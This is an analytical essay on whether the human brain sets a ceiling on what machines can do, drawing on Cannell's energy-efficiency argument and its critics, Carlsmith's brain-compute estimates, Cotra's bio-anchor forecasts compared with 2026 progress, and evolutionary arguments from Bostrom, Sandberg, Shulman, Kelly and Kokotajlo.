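Slow output and a small working memory are design faults only if a better design was available. The brain has to run on food and fit inside a skull, and compared with other designs under the same limits, it may be close to optimal. Some writers argue that no conventional computer could do much better on the same energy. If they are right, the brain might be a rough upper limit for what such a computer could do on that energy, whatever tasks the brain evolved for.

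### The limits a brain works within

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts. It makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but accounts for about 20 per cent of its energy use at rest, so a gram of brain uses about ten times as much energy as an average gram of the body. Hard thinking adds little to this. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) describes a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, who concluded that effortful tasks use only 5 per cent more energy than rest, or about one extra watt. An ancestor with a brain twice the size would therefore have needed extra food every day, even without hard problems to solve.

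Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 100 metres per second, and neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second. Thicker fibres are faster but take up more room, which is scarce because a baby's head has to pass through the birth canal and wiring already fills much of the adult brain. An adult has about 86 billion neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. Connecting every neuron directly to every other would take about 7 × 10²¹ connections, millions of times more than the brain has. Any design therefore has to trade speed, size, energy and connections against each other.

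### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum price for some steps in a computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Before the erasure, a memory cell could have held either 0 or 1, and afterwards it is in one known state. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total disorder to fall, so the surroundings must gain the disorder that the cell lost, and they gain it as heat. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is

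*E* = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Dividing the brain's power by this figure gives a ceiling on the number of bits it can erase:

20 watts ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹ joules) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

The brain's known activity is far below this ceiling. If its synapses pass on about 10¹⁴ signals a second, each signal accounts for about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, nearly 70 million times the Landauer minimum. If each signal did no more than erase a bit, the brain would be extremely wasteful. Any figure for the brain's efficiency depends heavily on what we count as its work. If we count only the ten or so bits per second of deliberate output, the brain uses 2 joules per bit, ten trillion times the figure for each synaptic signal.

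### Cannell's argument that the brain is near the limit

In an essay on the online forum LessWrong, *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argues that most of this gap is illusory because no practical computer can work near the Landauer minimum. Heat makes tiny components jitter, so a switch that uses only the minimum energy, about 0.02 electronvolts, ends up in the wrong state about 49 per cent of the time. At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate is about 1 per cent, and at 1 electronvolt errors are extremely rare. Reliable switching therefore needs about 50 times the minimum energy.

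Signals also have to travel. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that every tile has to spend the energy again to pass the bit on. This gives about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, close to what engineers measure in real chips. The brain contains roughly a million kilometres of fibres, or 10¹⁸ nanometres. If they carry an average of 10 bits per second, the wiring needs

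10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 watt

The last use of energy is the work done at the synapses. Cannell treats each signal at a synapse as a multiplication of the incoming signal by a stored strength. A device that multiplies using a varying quantity of charge needs many charged particles, because random variation in a small number would make the result imprecise. For 8-bit precision, which distinguishes 256 levels, he estimates 100,000 particles at about 0.1 electronvolts each, or roughly 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per multiplication. He estimates that all the synapses together use 0.1 to 1 watt.

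Wiring and synapses together would then need a watt or two. Cannell puts the brain's power at 10 watts, half the usual figure, and concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size.

He accepts that the brain could be smaller, probably by a factor of 10 in radius, but says that it would then overheat. A sphere with a tenth of the radius has a hundredth of the surface, so each square centimetre has to shed a hundred times as much heat. The temperature of an object that cools only by radiation rises with the fourth root of that quantity:

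100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2

By his calculation the shrunken brain would reach about 1,180 kelvin, which is over 900 °C.

Cannell explains the brain's slowness in a similar way. Energy use rises in proportion to how often the parts switch, so a brain running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts, and one running a million times faster would need 10 megawatts. With a fixed amount of power, a designer can build a small, fast memory or a huge, slow one, and he argues that the latter is better for learning. As evidence, he estimates that the sensory information a person receives in a lifetime and the capacity of the synapses are both about 10¹⁵ bits. I would not put much weight on this match, since the estimates are rough and a learner doesn't need to store everything it senses.

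Other species provide better evidence. Primates, whales and elephants separately evolved large brains of similar scale. The neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, has about 20 billion neurons in humans by Cannell's figures, 6 billion in elephants and 37 billion in long-finned pilot whales. If a much better design had been easy to evolve, one of these lineages might have evolved it. But they are hardly independent tests, because all three inherited the same kinds of cell and the same basic brain plan.

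The essay is mainly about hardware. Cannell does not directly address what he calls software efficiency, meaning how well the brain's learned algorithms suit important tasks. A brain could waste almost no energy and still use a poor method for keeping track of variables in a program. So even if he is right about energy, the claim that selection did not fit the brain to programming could still be true.

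### What the critics found

In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, an admirer of Cannell's essay offered money for a technical review because hardly anyone had examined its claims. More than a hundred comments followed. Four people won $150 each, according to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. The organiser, a self-described layman, rewarded new technical arguments and left readers to judge who was right.

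One winner, who writes as DaemonicSigil, had attacked the argument about reliability in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Holding a bit securely does take much more than the Landauer minimum, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Only *kT* ln 2 has to become heat. DaemonicSigil also points out that nothing forces a computer to multiply with quantities of charge. By the Landauer rule, a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers has a minimum cost of less than

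2 × 8 × 0.02 = 0.32 electronvolts

whereas Cannell's method requires thousands. And moving a bit has no minimum cost at all. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for nothing.

Cannell answered that brains and ordinary computers turn all the energy of each signal into heat, and that machines able to recover that energy may never be practical. But he agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". This concession is important because an unconventional machine could exceed such limits, which would be impossible if they were set by thermodynamics.

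Another winner, spxtr, tested Cannell's figure for wiring against a real cable. Suppose someone feeds 1 watt at 5 gigahertz into 100 metres of a certain rigid coaxial cable, which loses about 0.9 watts as heat. The most information the cable can carry is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *B* is the bandwidth, *S* the power that arrives and *N* the power of the noise. With only thermal noise, this comes to about 160 billion bits per second. The loss is therefore about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while Cannell's lower bound was about 10. The cable beats the supposed bound by a factor of well over a hundred. It is also a couple of centimetres thick, so it is no use inside a skull or a chip, but one counterexample is enough to show that the bound is not a law of physics. On spxtr's account, wires in chips use as much energy as they do because of many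 engineering constraints.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also won, rejected Cannell's model of a wire as a row of tiles, each copying a bit from its neighbour. On a chip, a signal crosses a wire a tenth of a millimetre long in about a picosecond. If the voltage at one end rises over a hundred picoseconds, it rises along the whole wire together rather than tile by tile. Nerve fibres work a little more like the tiles, because channels along the fibre regenerate the signal as it travels. Cannell's model may therefore describe brains better than chips, but in that case the high energy use comes from building with cells.

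Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised a simpler doubt. Cannell had disputed his claim that the brain is a million times less efficient than physics allows. In the contest thread, Yudkowsky noted that a single signal at a synapse involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cells must pump back afterwards. He found it incredible that such a process could be within a factor of a thousand of the physical limit. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores and adjusts its own strength, which requires precision and therefore many particles. Another commenter thought this confused the computation needed to model a synapse with the computation the synapse performs. If much of what happens at a synapse is just chemistry that a good model would have to reproduce, the brain does less useful computation, and is less efficient, than Cannell assumes.

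The argument about size was also weak. Blood cools the brain and fans cool chips, so a formula for objects that cool only by radiation is little help in estimating how hot either would get. Cannell said he had meant it as a starting point and his main conclusions did not depend on it.

The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it and called the tile model probably invalid, but still took the trade-offs between size, speed and energy seriously. That verdict seems fair. The brain may well be a very good compromise for a machine made of living cells that has to stay at body temperature, but the contest produced no good reason to think that it is close to the limit for computers in general.

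### When energy is plentiful

If Cannell is right on every point, a conventional computer of the brain's size could not do much more than a brain on the same power. A computer running on a thousand times the power could still do far more, just as the animal with two units of attention in the earlier model outperformed every animal with one.

One contributor to the contest thread pointed out that a server that matched a person but used a thousand times the brain's power would still cost less in electricity than the minimum wage. Such a server would draw 20 kilowatts, which at 15 US cents per kilowatt-hour, for example, costs $3 an hour. Cannell largely agreed, but added that efficiency matters a great deal for robots, and that the whole world's power supply, which he put at under 5 terawatts, would run only 250 million such servers.

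Energy efficiency was vital to our ancestors because they had to find every calorie they used. A company with plenty of electricity may prefer a less efficient design that is faster or easier to build.

### How much computing the brain does

Comparing a brain with a computer by ability requires an estimate of the brain's computing power. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software.

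Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its performance. A simple version starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If modelling one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, modelling the whole brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which is the range he finds plausible.

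Carlsmith's functional method starts with a part of the brain whose function machines can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. He gives this method less weight because nobody is sure what else the visual cortex does, and the retina may not be typical. The limit method starts from the Landauer ceiling of 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. This corresponds to fewer FLOP per second, because an arithmetic operation on a conventional computer usually erases many bits. He also briefly discusses a fourth method, based on how much information moves around the brain.

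He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent. He warns that the evidence is far from conclusive.

These figures estimate how much computation would suffice, and the true minimum could be much lower. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes an enormous number of operations, while a laptop can do the same sum in one operation. According to a comment on the contest's results, the same distinction applies to Carlsmith's mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain rather than the amount the brain performs.

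### A brain and a data centre

The H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, can in theory do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about twice Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. The figure for the chip comes from *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used for AI. Epoch AI also describes a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, with computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. The data centre can therefore do about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second. The table divides this by the low, central and high figures for one brain.

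| FLOP per second for one brain | Brains' worth of computing in the data centre | Watts for each brain's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 140 million | 8 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.4 million | 800 |
| 10¹⁷ | 14,000 | 80,000 |

On the central estimate of the brain's computing, the brain, which uses 20 watts, is about 40 times as efficient as the data centre. On the highest estimate it is about 4,000 times as efficient, and on the lowest it is less efficient. Whether brains still do more computing per joule than chips therefore depends on how much computing the brain does, which nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand. The comparison of total power is much less uncertain, and this one site can draw as much power as 55 million brains.

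The comparison overstates the chips' performance, since an 8-bit operation is less precise than a standard FLOP. Chips also seldom reach their theoretical speed because they have to wait for data. Synapses avoid this wait by storing information where they use it. Cannell calculated that a single 2021 chip was fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but that holding the network in memory would take about a thousand chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report that compares AI hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP per second.

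### Cotra's forecasts from the brain

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) used Carlsmith's work to forecast when AI would become transformative, meaning that it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several brain-based quantities, which she called anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. She then estimated when somebody would be able to afford that much computation.

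The simplest is the computation that a brain does while a person grows up. Allowing about 32 years, or a billion seconds, this is

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra thought that if this anchor was right, there was an even chance that a thousand times as much computing would be enough for a machine. She adjusted the figure upwards mainly because machines learned much less efficiently than children. The language model GPT-3, for instance, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. Even after the adjustment, she was sceptical of the anchor, because it implied that rich companies could already have trained a transformative system, and they had not.

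At the other extreme, she estimated the computation done by all nervous systems since the first ones evolved. She assumed 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a tiny worm, about 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra put most weight on anchors that combine the brain's computing speed with the way artificial neural networks learn. The formula is

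training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*

where *F* is the computation the model does for each second's worth of human experience, *H* is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped, and *N* is how many such stretches of experience it needs. She set *F* at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. *N* grows with the number of adjustable values in the network, for which her central estimate was 3 × 10¹⁴. If the network needs roughly one stretch of 30 seconds for each value, the total is

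10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10³² FLOP

The total is far larger if it takes months to find out whether a change was an improvement, as it might for a skill like running a company. Epoch AI summarised her median estimates and the weight she gave to each.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
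| Number of values set by the size of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned the last 10 per cent to the possibility that all the anchors were too low. This gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100.

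### How the forecasts compare with 2025 and 2026

The date now looks much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that most current forecasts of AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks) fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computing fairly well. Her large mistake was to expect better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the actual improvement was about 200 per cent.

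Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computing, which takes better algorithms into account, would grow 3.6-fold each year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective computing by about 600 and the second by about 140,000. Putting the measured rates into an updated version of the model moves its forecast for AGI to about 2030.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's figures from September 2026 is that of Grok 4, a model by Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is 500 times Cotra's unadjusted figure for a human lifetime. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ for one of the leading models of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. To compare this with anchors that assume the methods of 2020, we have to allow for six years in which training became about three times as efficient each year:

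1.3 × 10²⁷ × 3⁶ ≈ 10³⁰ FLOP

The result is about a hundred times the median for the lifetime anchor and a hundredth of the median for the neural network with quick feedback. This puts 2026 models near the low end of Cotra's range, where she assigned little probability.

When Alexander wrote, the evaluator METR had found that AI systems could complete software tasks that take people hours and were close to managing a full day's work. By November 2026, METR estimated that the best public models could complete tasks that take people up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. No AI system has yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so nobody can say which anchor was closest.

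Training computation is an imperfect guide to a model's ability. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, notes that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

Cotra estimated that the AI of 2020 was roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. *Open Thread 422* reports a weakness in this method, found by David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog. Such comparisons would have given almost the same answer in 2000 or 2040, even though AI algorithms changed enormously over that time.

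The late date is mostly due to the error about algorithms, so it is not evidence that Carlsmith's figure for the brain is wrong. But that figure alone is little help in estimating how much computation training needs, because Cotra could start from the same 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and reach either 10²⁴ or 10³⁷ FLOP, depending on her assumptions about how machines learn.

### How much of the brain programming needs

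Carlsmith and Cotra both started from the whole brain, but evolutionary mismatch gives a reason to think this overestimates the computing a machine would need. Much of the brain serves vision, movement and the control of the body, which mattered far more to our ancestors than they do to someone writing code. A machine built only to program could leave out most of these functions.

The potential saving looks huge when measured in neurons. By standard counts, the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, has about 69 billion neurons, or 80 per cent of the total. The cerebral cortex has about 16 billion, or 19 per cent, and the rest of the brain has less than 1 billion.

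However, the number of neurons is a poor measure of computing. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny cells with only about four inputs each, while a typical neuron in the cortex has thousands. In an estimate based on synapses, like Carlsmith's, the cortex therefore already accounts for most of the brain's computing, and leaving out the cerebellum would lower the total only slightly. Larger reductions would have to come from within the cortex, where vision alone takes up roughly a quarter of the area.

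If programming needed only a tenth of the brain's computing power (an invented share, since nobody has measured it), Carlsmith's central estimate would fall from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a modest change in a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The training requirement would fall further. Cotra notes that a model that does a tenth as much computing per second also has fewer parameters to learn, so the requirement falls about a hundredfold in her neural network anchors. With effective computing growing 10.7-fold a year, that would bring a forecast forward by about two years.

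Even a tenth may be too low, because abstract thought seems to use regions that evolved for other work. Reading uses part of the visual system, and arithmetic builds on an older sense of quantity in the parietal lobe. If Pinker is right that people understand a variable partly by thinking of an object in a place, then programming also uses regions that process space. The cerebellum contributes to language. To subtract these regions from the total, we would need to know what they add to the task.

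A person may also need sight and movement to acquire ideas that they later use without either. Language models have learned to program from text alone, so the finished skill doesn't require a body. But people with bodies wrote that text, and the models may have acquired from it some of what those people learned by seeing and handling things.

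## When does mismatch show that a better design is possible?

A machine that runs on mains electricity and has no body to steer avoids several of the brain's limits, but that does not mean anyone can build one that programs better than a person. Natural selection has produced many things that engineers cannot. For example, a bacterium in a solution of sugar and salts can assemble a complete copy of itself in about an hour, and engineers have built no machine that comes close to doing this.

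Bostrom and Sandberg argue that because doctors often fail even to repair the body, a proposal to improve a healthy one deserves suspicion. They therefore pose the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" In an updated version of the argument, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) compare this to G. K. Chesterton's advice that nobody should clear away a fence before finding out what it is for.

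Both versions are about enhancing people with drugs, genes or other means, but the question is just as useful for machines. If some way of thinking is so good, why don't brains already use it? Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer, one for each thing that any claim about an optimal design has to state, namely the environment, the measure and the limits.

### Changed trade-offs

The best compromise for ancestral life may be a poor one now. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, according to Bostrom and Sandberg, whereas many modern jobs require statistics, calculus or programming. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve people's mathematics and reading, because selection favoured general learning ability but hardly ever these particular skills. The changes might leave less cortex for smell, planning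 movements, navigating by landmarks or seeing motion. For a forager, those losses would have outweighed the gains, but they might be acceptable to an accountant who navigates by phone.

Dyslexia may involve a trade-off of this kind, since it seems to go with unusual visual and spatial abilities that could once have been useful. Bostrom and Sandberg suppose that dyslexia might be much rarer if people had been writing for a couple of million years and had needed to read in order to reproduce. They also mention a proposal that attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a readiness to respond that suited earlier environments. Drugs such as methylphenidate can shift the balance from more relaxed and wandering thought towards sustained concentration, but this doesn't show that distractibility ever helped our ancestors.

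A machine's builders can avoid many of these trade-offs. A program that writes code has no sense of smell to give up, and it does not have to find its own food, so it is not limited to the brain's tight energy budget.

### Different goals

Selection favours traits that leave more descendants, but people value other things. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that greater mathematical ability could be good for a person even if it reduced the number of their children. They add that anyone who makes this argument should be able to say how the change would harm reproduction, and should be willing to accept that effect. Otherwise the change might have an unknown side effect that nobody wants. For example, Bostrom and colleagues note that a strain of mice engineered to have better memories was also more sensitive to pain.

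Machines meet this condition easily in one respect. A person absorbed in mathematics might neglect food, courtship and children, but a computer has no need of them. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that most of the brain's inborn complexity may serve to keep its owner pursuing survival and reproduction, and may add little to what the brain can do. If so, a machine could be equally capable and much simpler. However, its builders also need it to pursue their goals, which might require some complexity too.

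### Tools that evolution lacked

Evolution could probably never have made silicon chips, just as it could not have made titanium bones. It also works by small steps. The human appendix can become dangerously inflamed, and Bostrom and Sandberg explain that a smaller one is more prone to inflammation. Selection therefore cannot gradually remove it, even if people would be better off without one. The appendix is at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse although a large one would help. An engineer can work backwards from the desired result and make all the necessary changes together.

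Selection is also slow. Suppose that one copy of a gene in 10,000 carries a useful variant with selective advantage *s*. The logarithm of the odds rises by about *s* each generation, so the time the variant takes to reach half the population is

ln(9,999) / *s* ≈ 9.2 / *s* generations

A rare genetic variant with a reproductive advantage of 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread to half the population. With an advantage of 10 per cent, it takes 92 generations, or 2,300 years. Writing has existed for about 200 generations, so a rare variant that helped only with reading would have needed an average advantage of nearly 5 per cent to reach half the population by now, and hardly anyone could read for most of that time.

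Bostrom and Sandberg warn against using this answer too freely. Even if evolution could not have used a particular means, it might have achieved the same effect in another way. Evolution's inability to make memory chips therefore doesn't by itself explain why human working memory holds only about four items, since evolution could presumably have set aside more neurons for it.

Human working memory may be limited for several reasons, and in such cases Bostrom and Sandberg recommend checking what would follow from each. If a larger working memory would have used too much energy, a machine with a power supply can have one. The same is true if it would have brought ancestral people little benefit. But if extra items would have interfered with one another, a machine might have the same problem. An ordinary computer avoids it by storing each value separately, so all three explanations allow a better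 design for tracking the variables in a program. That may not hold for a system that has to notice connections among thousands of items, because storing them separately does not show which ones belong together.

Powell and Buchanan object that the challenge assumes evolution is nearly perfect. Bostrom and colleagues reply that it is a way to find out where evolution is not. Someone who overrates evolution will reject some good ideas, but can be more confident in those that pass. If selection produced poor designs even by ancestral standards, machines have more room to improve on the brain than mismatch alone suggests.

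### Adjusting a brain and building a mind

Bostrom and Sandberg's car comparison depends on the car already working. They say that designing and building a car from scratch is much harder than fitting new wheels, so they can be optimistic about enhancement without supposing that human engineers are as good as evolution. A drug taken to aid concentration acts on a brain that already sees, remembers, speaks and learns, and the drug's inventor did not have to know how to produce any of these abilities.

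The builders of an AI system have to produce them all, or at least those the task requires. All three answers can explain why a better programmer than the human brain might be possible and why evolution did not produce it, but none of them shows that people have the skill to make one. Bostrom and colleagues add in a footnote that it will become more reasonable to expect to beat evolution "at its own game" as technology advances, but mismatch does not support this judgement about technology.

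In practice, the contrast is less sharp than the comparison with cars suggests. Language models start with random values, but they learn from an enormous amount of text written by people, so their builders do not have to rediscover arithmetic or grammar. AI developers can also test a bad design and discard it without injuring a patient. They still have to find a learning method that can use the text, and existing brains help with that indirectly.

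### Four conclusions of different strength

People who argue from mismatch to machines may have any of four conclusions in mind, and each needs further premises.

| Conclusion | What it needs besides mismatch |
|---|---|
| Nobody has shown that the brain is a ceiling | No other good reason to think it is one |
| Better designs exist | A stated measure, environment and limits, and a physically possible design that does better by them |
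| Engineers can reach better designs | A way of finding them with the time, money and computing available |
| The best designs are unlike brains | Evidence that they differ greatly from brains in hardware, learning method, internal representations or pattern of abilities |

If engineers can reach a better design than the brain, then one exists, and if one exists, the brain is not the upper limit. The claim that the best designs are unlike brains is not a step in this argument, because the best design could be very unlike a brain and still be too hard for anyone to find.

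Mismatch gives good support to the claim that nobody has shown the brain to be a ceiling. It weakens one reason for believing in a ceiling, that evolution had a very long time to perfect the brain, because evolution was not perfecting it for programming. Mismatch is no reply to a different kind of reason, such as Cannell's argument that the brain is close to the physical limits on computing.

Mismatch gives us reason to expect that better designs exist, but it doesn't show how much better they could be. The ancestral compromise could be far from the best one for programming or within 1 per cent of it. For narrow tasks, one example is enough to show that a better design is possible, as pocket calculators do for arithmetic. For broader abilities, much of the argument rests on biological limits. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about superintelligence, says that evolution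 left human intelligence at its current level because of constraints such as slow neurons and the width of the birth canal. It says that a machine could send signals about four million times as fast as nerve fibres do, and that the brain cannot quickly carry out any computation that needs more than about a hundred steps in sequence. A machine can do long sequences quickly, and its builders can add hardware or edit its software.

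These advantages are real, but listing them doesn't tell us how to design a better system. A machine that uses a bad method will still give bad answers, however fast it runs. The same chapter predicted that machines would benefit from being built around approximations to ideal Bayesian reasoning. Today's leading systems are neural networks trained on data, so they don't get that advantage automatically.

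### Kelly's doubts about a higher level

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that the idea of a level above the human one is confused, because intelligence is not one quantity. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand nuts, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus on one scale. Kelly sees human intelligence as a particular type that evolved to keep one species alive, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun also considers it specialised. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, each better than ours in some ways and worse in others.

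He also doubts that intelligence can grow without limit, because temperature, speed and every other physical quantity seem to be finite. He then asks what evidence there is that people are not already at the limit: "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

A limit can exist and still be very far away. A sprinter runs at about 10 metres per second and light travels at about 300 million, so the existence of a maximum speed is no reason to think that sprinters are near it. Kelly's own account also makes it unlikely that people are at the limit. If the human mind is one evolved type, "stuck in the corner somewhere" among all possible minds, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were the best possible at programming, which it did not evolve to do.

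Kelly's argument about trade-offs is stronger. He says that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, and that a general-purpose mind will lose to specialised ones at their own tasks. But this holds for a fixed amount of resources. In the earlier model of attention, an animal with two units still faces a trade-off, and a specialist with two units could beat it at either task, but it can do better than an animal with one unit both at the desk and at noticing danger.

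In 2017 Kelly found no evidence that AI's abilities were growing exponentially, and thought that only the resources going into it were growing that fast. AI systems have improved greatly since then, and the best can now do software tasks that take people a day or more. This progress does not refute his view that intelligence has many dimensions, and it cannot show where it will stop.

He also objects that thinking alone does not solve problems like cancer, because cells take time to grow and somebody has to do the experiments. That limits what a better mind could achieve and how quickly, but it has little bearing on whether a better mind is possible, except that inventing one also requires experiments. He concedes at the end that he could be wrong about all of this.

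### What evolution shows about the difficulty for engineers

Some writers argue that if evolution, which has no foresight, produced human intelligence, then engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, find that this argument needs two further premises. One is that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. The other is that whatever was not extremely hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers.

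Our existence does not show that intelligence was easy to evolve. Even if it evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced intelligence there. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be collected only where there are observers.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the bias. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is a reason to favour theories on which there are many observers, and so strongly favours theories on which intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group, such as all evolved intelligent beings. All of these beings come from planets where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved on Earth is no evidence about how hard it was to evolve.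 The evidence has to come from the details of evolutionary history.

Complex behaviour evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since evolved good memories and tool use separately from our own ancestors. The selection effect guarantees that we will find intelligence in our own line of descent, but not that we will find these abilities elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom caution that an octopus's brain might work in a way that could never scale up to human intelligence, much as a chess program cannot simply be enlarged into a general thinker.

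Another detail is timing. Call a step in evolution hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that complete all the steps within their habitable period *T*, the share that do so by time *t* is therefore

(*t* / *T*)ⁿ

On one estimate, humans appeared about 4.4 billion years into a habitable period of 5.5 billion, or 0.8 of the way through. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, of such planets would have finished this early, and with twenty the figure is about 1 per cent. A very large number of hard steps is therefore unlikely. The same model implies that at most one hard step probably occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

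Together, these details support the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, at least after nervous systems existed. Even so, engineers could not simply copy the process. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating each with a simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, so running a billion years of evolution in one year would need

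10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP per second

That is several quadrillion times the capacity of the data centre in New Carlisle. Their full range runs from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the models of neurons are.

Engineers could avoid much of the work evolution did to produce intelligence. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immune defences against parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say that engineers could reduce the work by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, so the size of the reduction is unknown. Mismatch helps to explain why a reduction is possible, but the premise that engineers could achieve it needs evidence about engineering.

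### Kokotajlo's birds and aircraft

Sceptics often argue that AI will struggle to match the brain because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood. *Why Brains Beat AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the brain probably has thousands of mechanisms that AI lacks, and that these, along with its ability to rewire itself and to learn from other people, may be necessary for AGI.

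Kokotajlo thinks that such lists are almost no evidence, because evolution would have produced a complex and efficient brain even if a simple and wasteful one worked just as well. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators far more opportunities. But refinements required almost no extra resources, because selection was already testing millions of animals in every generation.

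The argument is easiest to see in terms of odds. Let "simple" be the theory that a large, simple network is enough for powerful AI. Then

odds of "simple" after seeing the brain = odds before × P(complex brain | simple) / P(complex brain | not simple)

If evolution makes complex brains either way, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the odds hardly change. With invented values of 0.95 and 0.99, for example, someone who started at 50 per cent would move only to 49 per cent.

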